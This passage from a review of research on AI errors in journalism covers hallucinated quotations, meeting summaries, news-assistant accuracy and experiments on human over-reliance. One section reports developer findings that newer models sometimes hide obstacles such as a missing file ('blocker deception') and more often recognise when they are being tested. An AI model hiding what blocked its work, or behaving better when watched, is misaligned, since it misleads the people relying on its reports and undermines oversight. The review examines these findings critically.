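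Hagar and colleagues conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations", but their own results don't fully support this. Several of the hallucinations contained made-up quotations, which are among the most serious errors a newspaper can publish.

An invented example shows why a lost attribution is hard to notice. A council's consultation report contains this sentence: "The library workers' union fears that closing the Northfield and Elm Road branches, which would save £310,000, will leave older residents without internet access." A chat model's summary reads: "Closing the Northfield and Elm Road branches would save £310,000 but leave older residents without internet access." A reporter who checks the branch names and the figure will find them correct, and a search for "internet access" will lead to the right page, but the summary no longer attributes the prediction to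 the union. The union's members have jobs that depend on the decision, so a reporter would normally name the union and ask the council for a reply. If the newspaper prints the summary's version, it states the union's prediction as fact.

Hagar and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to spot than a wrong date because they sound plausible and fit the story people expect. That inference is reasonable, but they did not test it by giving the answers to journalists and checking which errors the journalists missed.

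The error rates are rough. The documents covered one topic, and only one person judged whether descriptions of sources were unsupported, which can be a matter of interpretation. The rates also depended heavily on the choice of questions. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors at every sample size when comparing the court decision with the newspaper article, and that question produced five of their ten faulty answers. If all three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still do this well or better by chance about 7 percent of the time. The researchers credit its citations, but the tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents, and the test could not separate these causes. They describe the findings as directional. The kinds of error are more likely to carry over to other stories than the percentages are.

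### Summaries of meetings

AI tools did better than people in one of the 2025 tests, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter who teaches at New York University, and her team gave transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York State to four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used three prompts for a short summary of about 200 words and three for a long one of about 500. They ran every prompt five times, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, and compared the results with summaries written by people.

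All the chatbots except Gemini wrote better short summaries than people did, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document", produced the most accurate summaries. ChatGPT-4o did best overall, and less than 1 percent of its facts were wrong or made up. A chatbot took about a minute to write each summary, while a person took three to four hours, so the tools would save a lot of time for a reporter who covers several councils.

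The long summaries contained about half the facts in the human versions and more hallucinations than the short ones. Some of the gap may reflect different choices about what to include, since even two careful people would pick different facts from a three-hour meeting. But a missing fact is hard to detect because it doesn't make any sentence in the summary wrong. The team advised against publishing long summaries and suggested using them for background, perhaps when a reporter has no time to read the transcript. However, that reporter is also the least able to notice if the summary leaves out a vote.

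People also drop qualifications when they report findings. Tangermann covered the same test for the technology site Futurism in *Tests Show That Top AI Models Are Making Disastrous Errors*, and wrote that the long summaries omitted roughly half the facts in the transcripts and minutes. Schellmann's team had measured the omissions against the human summaries, so its finding was much milder. Futurism's headline also applied "disastrous" to the use of AI models for journalism in general, whereas Columbia Journalism Review had used "disaster" only for a separate test of research tools.

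### Scientific research

The separate test covered tools that find scientific papers. A science reporter who gets a press release about a new study needs to know what other researchers have found and who might disagree. Schellmann's team gave five tools (Elicit, Semantic Scholar, ResearchRabbit, Inciteful and Consensus) four award-winning papers and asked for related work. They compared the results with the 31 to 79 sources that each paper's literature review cited. Most tools found less than 6 percent of those sources and often none, although Semantic Scholar once found about half.

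This was a severe standard, because a tool got no credit for a relevant paper that the original researchers had not cited. The team also did not measure how closely a second group of experts would have matched the first. The chief executive of Consensus replied that the company would not expect to outperform scientists writing award-winning papers. The small overlap between the tools' lists is harder to excuse. Most tools also returned different results when the team repeated the test a few days later. A reporter who relied on one of these lists could miss published criticism of the study and have no sign that it existed.

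Chat models also make errors when they summarise a single paper. Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers, described a 2025 study in which AI tools failed to summarise scientific papers and abstracts accurately. The typical error is overgeneralisation, a claim broader than the research supports. For example, a trial might find that a drug reduced falls among 60 women over 70 during six months. A summary that reads "the drug reduces falls in older people" extends the result to men and to any length of treatment, and the present tense makes it sound settled. Checking the numbers would not catch these errors because the summary no longer contains any numbers.

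The press team at the journal *Science* had reached a similar judgement with much older models. It began testing ChatGPT Plus on research summaries in 2023 and concluded that the chatbot could "transcribe" research but not "translate" it, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*. OpenAI has replaced those models several times since, so the verdict is now mainly of historical interest.

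### Questions about the news

The largest test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), examined what chatbots tell the public. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and other members. In June and July 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, gives a figure of 81 percent when minor problems are included.

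A "significant issue" can be a sourcing problem as well as a false statement. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, for example when an assistant credited a broadcaster with a claim it had not made. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 percent of answers, which is a better measure of how often the content itself was seriously wrong. Some answers also presented opinion or satire as fact, much as the tools in the TikTok test had done.

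Gemini considerably raised the overall rate of significant issues. The EBU and BBC found significant issues in 76 percent of its answers and significant sourcing problems in 72 percent, while every other assistant was below 25 percent on sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant issues in about 35 percent of theirs on average.

The assistants seemed to be improving. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. The comparable figure in the later EBU study, which replaces the older one, was 37 percent. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but it does not appear to have published another round. Its members also have a stake in the findings, since they are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media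 pluralism.

The study tested consumer assistants, which answer questions from whatever they know or can find online. A newsroom tool that searches only documents a reporter has chosen has fewer chances to pick a bad source, so the 45 percent should not be read as an error rate for such tools. The figure is more relevant to a reporter who opens ChatGPT to catch up on an unfamiliar story. The companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists other faults that reporter could encounter, including unverifiable claims about sources, an over-confident tone, and answers that change to suit the wording of the question, a category in which it includes sycophancy.

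### Newer models and undisclosed obstacles

OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 by November 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the document or meeting tests on models that recent. The error rates from those tests date from mid-2025, and current rates could be much lower. AI tools still make up quotations, however. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a workshop in May that listed newsrooms' own AI tools inventing quotes in summaries among journalism's current problems, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

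Developers run their own hallucination tests, but outsiders can find these hard to interpret. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in 2026. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the accompanying technical document did not give the number of test items. An editor cannot tell from such a score whether the test resembled a reporter's work. Jaźwińska, in *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*, argues that without independent testing, news organisations risk adopting tools whose weaknesses are hidden by company claims. Informal trials are no substitute for such testing. Jeremy Merrill, a journalist at the *Washington Post*, told Schellmann that after spot checks he still could not say whether a tool was 60 or 95 percent accurate.

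Models also sometimes fail to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that the two new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

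These tasks were not journalistic, but reporters now give models similar ones. A reporter might upload five years of council accounts and ask how spending on libraries has changed. If the file for the third year will not open, the model could work out a trend from the other four and present it without mentioning the gap. Every figure in the answer might be correct, so a reporter who checked each one against the accounts would find nothing wrong unless they noticed the missing year. The effect on the reporter is the same whether the model hid the problem or failed to report it.

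OpenAI's tests may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that behaves better when tested could omit more in ordinary use, though the tests cannot show whether this one does.

A reporter who checks only names and numbers would miss most of the errors in this table.

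| Error | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Opinion stated as fact | Find the passage in the source and see who is speaking |
| Unsupported description of a document | Look in the document for its stated purpose and audience |
| Invented quotation | Search the source or recording for the exact words |
| Claim credited to the wrong source | Open the cited source and find the claim there |
| Outdated information | Check the source's date and look for later reports |
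| Overgeneralised research finding | Compare the claim with the people and conditions in the study |
| Important fact left out | Compare the summary with the agenda, minutes or full text |
| Undisclosed obstacle | Compare the files supplied with those the model opened |
| Agreement with a false premise | Ask again in neutral words, then check the source |

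## Controlled experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Checking AI output against its source exposes most errors, but only if someone does the check and acts on the result. Researchers measure how often people catch errors by giving participants AI output whose accuracy the researchers already know and recording what the participants do with it. Few of these experiments have involved journalists. Most tested teachers, doctors or members of the public, so they are better evidence of how people in general respond to AI output than of what happens in a newsroom.

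### Measuring reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose a chat model makes ten statements about a council budget, eight right and two wrong. A reporter who keeps one of the wrong statements and deletes two of the right ones has an over-reliance of 50 percent and an under-reliance of 25 percent. The reporter has judged seven of the ten statements correctly, an overall accuracy of 70 percent.

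Accuracy combines the two rates:

accuracy = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

Here a is the share of the model's outputs that are right. The closer a is to 1, the harder it is to detect over-reliance from the accuracy.

Two groups can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw each answer with the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers. Another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups were right 60.4 percent of the time, but the group with the reasoning trace accepted more of the wrong answers (54.0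 percent compared with 46.9 percent) and rejected fewer of the right ones (25.0 percent compared with 32.3 percent).

If both groups kept these habits with a model that was right 95 percent of the time, the group with the reasoning trace would be accurate about 74 percent of the time and the other group 67 percent. An editor who looked only at accuracy would choose the reasoning trace, even though the group that had it let more errors through. The difference in over-reliance could be due to chance, because each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers.

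### Prompt training for Swiss journalists

*The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training helps journalists use a chat model well. Twenty-nine journalists specialising in science communication completed the experiment at the Swiss National Science Foundation on 25 April 2024. Sixteen had more than ten years' experience, and 14 had a doctorate or equivalent.

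Each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the abstract of a medical paper into a social media post of up to 280 characters. They then all attended the same two-hour training session and wrote a second post about a different paper. One paper was about whether psychiatric hospitalisation reduces later suicide attempts, and the other was about exposure to gun violence and suicidal thoughts among Black adults in the United States. The researchers randomised which paper each journalist wrote about first, so that a difference in difficulty between the papers would not look like an effect of the training.

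The session taught the journalists to write better prompts, the instructions a user gives a chat model. They learned to include examples of the output they wanted, ask the model to work in steps and refine a prompt over several attempts. The part on risks covered bias, inequality and data privacy, but the course outline did not include checking output for errors.

A professor with experience in machine learning and medical research then scored the posts without knowing which came after the training. Factual errors included wrong numbers and causal claims the research could not support. One post, for example, said that gun violence "hits Black youth hard", although the study was about adults. The professor separately counted misrepresentations, such as using an unrelated hashtag or not mentioning the size of an effect, a strict standard for 280 characters. The table gives the average number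 per post, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, hospitalisation paper | 1.33 (0.81 to 1.85) | 0.92 (0.30 to 1.55) |
| Factual errors, gun violence paper | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.69) | 0.94 (0.44 to 1.43) |
| Misrepresentations, hospitalisation paper | 1.38 (0.90 to 1.85) | 0.62 (0.22 to 1.01) |
| Misrepresentations, gun violence paper | 1.08 (0.78 to 1.38) | 1.06 (0.93 to 1.20) |

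Averaged over the two papers, posts contained 0.86 factual errors before the training and 0.93 after it. Errors fell on the hospitalisation paper and rose on the gun violence paper, but neither change was statistically significant. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the effect of training may depend on how complex the paper is, but two papers are too few to test this. The journalists also switched papers after the training, so different people wrote the before and after posts about each paper. Those who started with the hospitalisation paper went from 1.33 errors per post to 0.94, and those who started with the gun violence paper went from 0.38 to 0.92. The second group may have had an easy paper first, or more careful writers.

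The journalists' rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase. Their rating of how helpful ChatGPT was fell from 4.93 to 4.76, which could be due to chance. In interviews, some compared its style to a "secondary school dissertation" and said its drafts needed substantial revision, so they were not accepting whatever it wrote. The researchers also asked 285 ordinary readers to rate the posts on qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness, and found no significant differences.

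An experiment of this size could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't show that prompt training is useless. It also provides little evidence of how journalists would handle current models. It did not measure over-reliance, because the researchers counted errors in the finished posts without separating ChatGPT's from the journalists' own. Still, the journalists felt more expert after two hours of training on prompts, with no sign that they made fewer factual errors overall. That gives editors who require training for chatbot use a reason to check what the course teaches.

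Experienced journalists can also miss a model's errors. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a case study of making short news videos, professionals missed several. The study also drew on a 14-week student newsroom.

### Help with judging the news

Journalists may also ask a chatbot whether a story is true. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested how such advice affects the public. The researchers showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and some saw or could choose to see verdicts from ChatGPT-3.5. About half of the participants were asked whether they believed each headline, and the rest whether they would share it.

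In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT labelled 18 of 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labelling three as true and four as false, with uncertain verdicts on 13. The experiment measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts did not significantly change it.

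ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines did harm in two situations. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by about 13 points, a clear case of over-reliance. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by about 9 points, though this result rests on only two headlines.

The comparison with human fact-checks is weaker evidence about trust than it seems. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT rarely confirmed that a headline was true, so people could have trusted both equally and still have learned less from ChatGPT. A current model that can search the web should confirm far more true headlines, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

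*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested over a month whether help from a chatbot affects people's own judgement. The study analysed data from 67 people in the United States and Britain who completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four headline-and-image pairs were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer.

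With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When people's first answer was wrong, they changed it after 81 percent of conversations. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they recognised fewer fakes.

This decline is between two tests that people took straight after using the chatbot, one in the first session and one in the last. MIT's article about the study, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* by Conner-Simons, instead describes it as a decline "compared to before the study started". Participants also took a test at the start of each session, which is a better measure of lasting skill. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been tired after the conversations,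 and no comparison group did the sessions without a chatbot. The study is good evidence that a month of help did not teach people to spot fakes, but the evidence that it made them worse at it is weak.

The study also cannot show whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers removed the six items that their system had misjudged before the study began. Participants discussed only items that the system had classified correctly in testing.

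### The same mistake with an AI label

Researchers can test whether people defer to a machine as such by showing everyone the same mistake and changing only its supposed source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were right. The score was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the score to a human colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

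Teachers who left a harsh score of 5 unchanged would be three points off. On average, teachers' grades were 1.38 points off when the score was labelled as coming from a colleague and 1.58 when it was labelled as coming from AI, a difference of about 14 percent. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers report a gap of 0.30 points, or a 22 percent larger error with the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

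The label mattered less than the score. Whatever the score's source, almost half of the error remained after the teachers' review when the score was too harsh, and well over half when it was too lenient, even though the list made the right grade easy to work out. Much of what looks like deference to AI may therefore be a general reluctance to move far from a number already on the page. A newsroom could have the same problem with a junior reporter's draft.

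The AI label had its clearest effects on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or rated their own technology skills highly. The differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain, but the results don't support leaving oversight to whoever is most comfortable with technology.

In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that the teachers rated AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague but deferred to it more when it was harsh. An editor therefore cannot assume that staff who say they distrust chatbots will check them more carefully. The paper argues that teachers deferred because they saw a harsh AI grader as competent and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings, which the researchers collected after the teachers had given their grades,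 so the cause remains unclear.

### Explanations and sources

Chat models usually give reasons for their answers, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of each. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from "Theta", an invented chat model. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

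| What Theta provided | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

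The percentages in the second column overstate deference. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so some participants would have answered wrongly even without Theta. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

Sources helped, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who opened none. Even those who opened a link usually answered wrongly, although the links were real and generally accurate. People also missed contradictions on the page itself. The wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave population figures that put its share at about half. When an explanation contradicted itself like this, participants still accepted the answer 70 percent of the time, compared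 with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent.

Whether to show an explanation along with the sources depends partly on how often the model is right. At the rates in the table, showing both gives higher overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 57 percent of the time, as any useful model would be. But a reporter who accepts a false statement may publish it, while one who rejects a correct statement loses only some time or a detail. Sources alone could therefore be the better choice for a newsroom, even if they lead to more mistakes in total.

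The type of explanation may also matter. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only an answer accepted 54.2 percent of the wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was 58.0 percent with a one-sided explanation and 46.9 percent with arguments for and against. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4 to 75.0 percent but left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, at 54.0 percent.

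Explanations helped much more in *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026). Participants compared a reliable answer with a less reliable one and said which they trusted more. They chose the reliable answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them. However, these explanations were unusually explicit, and some stated that an answer had no traceable origin or might miss important points. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60 percent of the comparisons. The experiment shows that people respond to an accurate warning, but a chat model could give such warnings reliably only if it could detect its own errors.

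Research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026) suggests why sources help more than explanations usually do. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. A chatbot's explanation that two libraries will close "because of falling revenue" does not make the claim any easier to check, but a link to the right page of the budget lets a journalist check it by reading a paragraph.

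### Expressions of uncertainty

If confident wording makes people believe wrong answers, the obvious remedy is to mark where a model's answers are uncertain. Experimenters have tried highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer and adding phrases such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues reviewed this work and report that only some of these methods help people rely on the right answers.

Even accurate confidence scores may not help people catch errors. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right from wrong among answers with the same score. If a tool accurately marks 20 statements about a budget as 80 percent certain, a reporter knows that about four are wrong but not which ones, and still has to check all 20. Accurate scores are more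 useful for deciding what to check first, but the confidence levels that chat models give are often inaccurate.

Readers can also misinterpret a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty. In the headline experiment, DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more after reading a ChatGPT response that was unsure whether they were true. Some may have taken the failure to refute a headline as weak support for it. Readers would be less likely to interpret "no source found, check before use" that way than "it is possible".

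### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. Users might have to enter their own judgement first, or the tool might show only part of its advice. For example, an editor could mark the doubtful claims in an article before seeing which ones a chat model has flagged. If the editor has marked a quotation that the model did not flag, the disagreement is visible and someone has to resolve it. If the editor had seen the model's list first, they might never have questioned the quotation.

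According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The failure was most marked among people with a low "need for cognition", who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their review that such people may also be the most likely to over-rely on AI.

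The method takes effort because the user does some of the work that the tool was meant to save. This is tolerable for a decision such as whether a claim needs a second source. It makes less sense for a summary of a 200-page budget, since a reporter who had to write one before seeing the model's version would no longer need the model. An easier option is to list beforehand what the summary should cover, such as libraries, social care and council tax. The list would help the reporter notice an omission, but not a false figure.

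The month-long study by Rani and colleagues shows signs of the same trade-off. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, participants tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation, but those who were asked such questions were better at spotting fakes before the chatbot helped. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and the second could arise because the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Danry, one of the lead researchers, called the choice "a trade-off between speed and effort".

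Another approach is to make the model's work easier to inspect. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which a tool split a data analysis into smaller steps and listed its assumptions, and users could edit both. This helped them verify and steer the results. With such a tool, a reporter analysing five years of council accounts could see, for instance, that the model had assumed a missing year followed the trend.

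### Rejecting correct output

People also reject correct AI output. Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. Ibrahim and colleagues list past errors, lack of interpretability and overconfidence in one's own ability among the possible causes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rejected a third of Theta's correct answers when these came without explanation or sources. Several gave sensible reasons, saying that a one-sentence answer felt incomplete or that missing links were a warning sign.

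Experts can give AI too little weight in their own field. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, which did not improve their performance on average, and more information about the patient, which did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and so missed much of the AI's potential benefit.

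They also treated the predictions and their own information as independent, which overstates the significance of agreement between the two. Reporters could make the same mistake with a chatbot. If a reporter has read in a press release that a library is losing money and a chatbot says so too, the chatbot may have taken the claim from the same press release. In that case, the agreement may feel reassuring but adds no evidence.

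These results complicate any plan to solve over-reliance by warning people about AI. If a warning makes reporters reject more output of every kind, they will publish fewer of the model's errors but also ignore it more often when it correctly flags their own. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which interventions reduced over-reliance on LLMs without making people better at judging when to rely on them. An experiment that reports only how many errors people accepted cannot show whether their judgement improved or they became more suspicious of all output.

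### The missing trials with journalists

None of these experiments tested a large number of working journalists on deadline with a current model. The Swiss experiment tested only 29 journalists, and their posts were exercises. Participants in the larger experiments had no sources to call, no editor and no byline at stake. Journalists might catch more errors than those participants because they check facts for a living and would have to answer for a mistake, or fewer because they work under time pressure and see large amounts of AI text that is nearly all correct.

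The high error rates in these experiments are a particular problem. Both Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues made half of the AI answers wrong to measure both kinds of mistake. A reporter who finds an error in every second answer will soon become suspicious, but may stop looking if only one answer in twenty is wrong. Over-reliance could therefore be higher in newsrooms than in the laboratory, even if the tools are much better.

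A convincing trial would have to be far larger than the Swiss one. Suppose reporters accept 50 percent of wrong statements and a new way of working reduces this to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need nearly 400 independent judgements of wrong statements in each group, and more if each reporter made several judgements. If the model was wrong 5 percent of the time, each group would have to review about 8,000 statements to encounter that many errors, so researchers would probably have to plant errors in drafts, with the newsroom's agreement, and before publication remove any that the journalists missed. They could assign the journalists at random to different ways of checking and record the time taken, the errors accepted and the correct statements rejected.

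## Studies and surveys of journalists using AI at work

Nobody seems to have run such a trial, but one research team watched a small newsroom use an AI tool for 14 weeks and recorded the mistakes that reached its editor. Other researchers have searched newspapers for AI-generated text, read chatbot conversation logs, or asked journalists what they do. These studies are closer to daily work than the experiments were, but in most of them nobody knew in advance which outputs were wrong.

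### Fourteen weeks in a student newsroom

For *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, researchers set up a social media team in a university newsroom and paid five journalism students to turn its articles into short videos for TikTok. Each student aimed to make one a week. One of the researchers, a faculty member, acted as editor. She discussed the videos with the group in weekly meetings, asked for changes and decided when each was ready to publish.

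The usual format was a role-play, in which one person plays two characters who talk about the news. To explain a teacher shortage, for example, a student played both the school district and the teachers' union. The students already reported for the newsroom, but they found it hard to recast a story this way.

The students used ReelFramer, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A student entered an article, and the tool extracted the people, places and activities in it. The student then chose an explanatory dialogue, a re-enactment or a comic analogy. ReelFramer proposed characters, a plot and the main facts, then used them to write a script. At each step the student could accept the output, edit it or ask for another version. The tool also produced storyboards, but none of the students used them.

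The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool. They called it a "creative springboard" and said they edited "about half" of the text it wrote, mainly to make it clearer and more accurate. The editor published 16 videos, which received more than 500,000 views in total. No earlier post on the newsroom's TikTok channel had received more than 3,000 views.

### The errors that reached the editor

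The editor recorded the errors in the first version of each video. She called an error major if the student had to refilm the whole video, and minor if refilming part of it was enough. After talking to the student, she decided who or what had introduced each error. She attributed 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI.

Few of these were false statements. The most common major error was a tone so positive that the video seemed like an advertisement. Other scripts were too long or had too few facts. Minor errors included confusing names for characters and odd phrases such as "a comedy of wonders". One script used "a little bird told me" where a news report would name its source.

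The students had spoken these lines on camera, so they had not pasted them in unread. When the editor asked why they had kept such phrases, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." The researchers see this as a sign of implicit trust in the AI. But a student who judged the line on its merits, but judged badly, might give the same answer without deferring to the AI. To tell deference from poor judgment, the researchers would have had to present some of the AI's scripts as a human writer's work, as the experiment with Greek teachers did when it changed the label on a mark.

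The students used the AI tool for 77 percent of the videos, and it accounted for 76 percent of the errors, so the counts do not show that it wrote worse scripts than the students would have written alone. The counts also leave out errors that the students removed themselves. The students rewrote about half of the AI's text before filming, so they may have caught many more errors than they missed.

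The students' editor, who was also a researcher on the study, was the only person who judged where each error came from. If a student edited an AI draft without correcting incorrect information in it, the editor counted the error as the AI's. A newspaper would be more likely to blame the reporter.

The students did reject some of the tool's output. For an article about doula services, ReelFramer suggested that the students play pregnant Black women in the story. They felt they could not do this respectfully, so they played concerned relatives instead. Another student found the tool's scripts too light-hearted for a story about domestic violence and wrote her own. Her video became the team's most popular by far. These problems may have been easier to see because spotting them did not require knowing what makes a good news video, which the students were still learning.

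### Improvement with practice

The researchers also counted the errors in each student's videos in the order the student made them.

| Student's video | Number made | Needed complete refilming | Errors from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sixth | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 30, but the paper lists only 26 major and minor errors from the AI, so the numbers are approximate. The improvement was also uneven. One student had to refilm the third, fourth and fifth videos completely, and only three of the five students made more than four videos.

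According to the editor, the students learned to anticipate the tool's suggestions and improved when they connected its output with professional standards. She corrected their work every week, so the study cannot show whether they would have improved through practice with the tool alone.

ReelFramer seems to have helped with the reporting as well as the format. One student found the task easy and made three of his four videos without the tool, but the editor judged that all three lacked enough information to publish. The researchers also showed videos to 42 other students. Of these, 56 percent said they would watch the videos made with ReelFramer, compared with 45 percent for a video that another student had made without it. About three quarters said they would watch one by the *Washington Post*. Only one video, about a basketball tournament, represented unaided student work, so its topic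 could explain the difference between the two student groups' results.

### Two television journalists

The researchers then ran a four-week version with professionals. Four journalists attended at least one training session, but only two, both from local US television stations, made any videos. Each made three, all with ReelFramer. Like the students, they said they edited about half of the AI's text. The editor still attributed four of their six major errors and five of their eight minor ones to the AI.

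In one video a character asked, "How about I come and start training my own railings?" The editor wondered whether "training railings" was a local expression. The journalist said no and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The journalist kept the line because the AI had written it, which makes this the study's clearest example of deference.

Both professionals made a third video that needed no changes. They adapted almost as soon as the editor pointed out the first errors, probably because they already had a strong sense of what counts as news. The researchers suggest that they deferred because they were experts in journalism but not in this kind of video. A court reporter who asks a chat model to analyse a spreadsheet could be in the same position.

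### AI text in American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI-generated text American newspapers publish. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a text into segments and estimates the likelihood that AI wrote each one. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, about 9 percent in total.

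Large newspapers published much less AI text than small ones. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles in papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent in smaller papers. It flagged 8 percent of articles in English but 31 percent of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Weather articles had the highest average score for AI text. At the newspaper group Advance Publications, Pangram flagged 81 percent of them. Weather reports are routine, and newspapers could automate them long before chat models, so this figure is weak evidence of how reporters handle harder stories.

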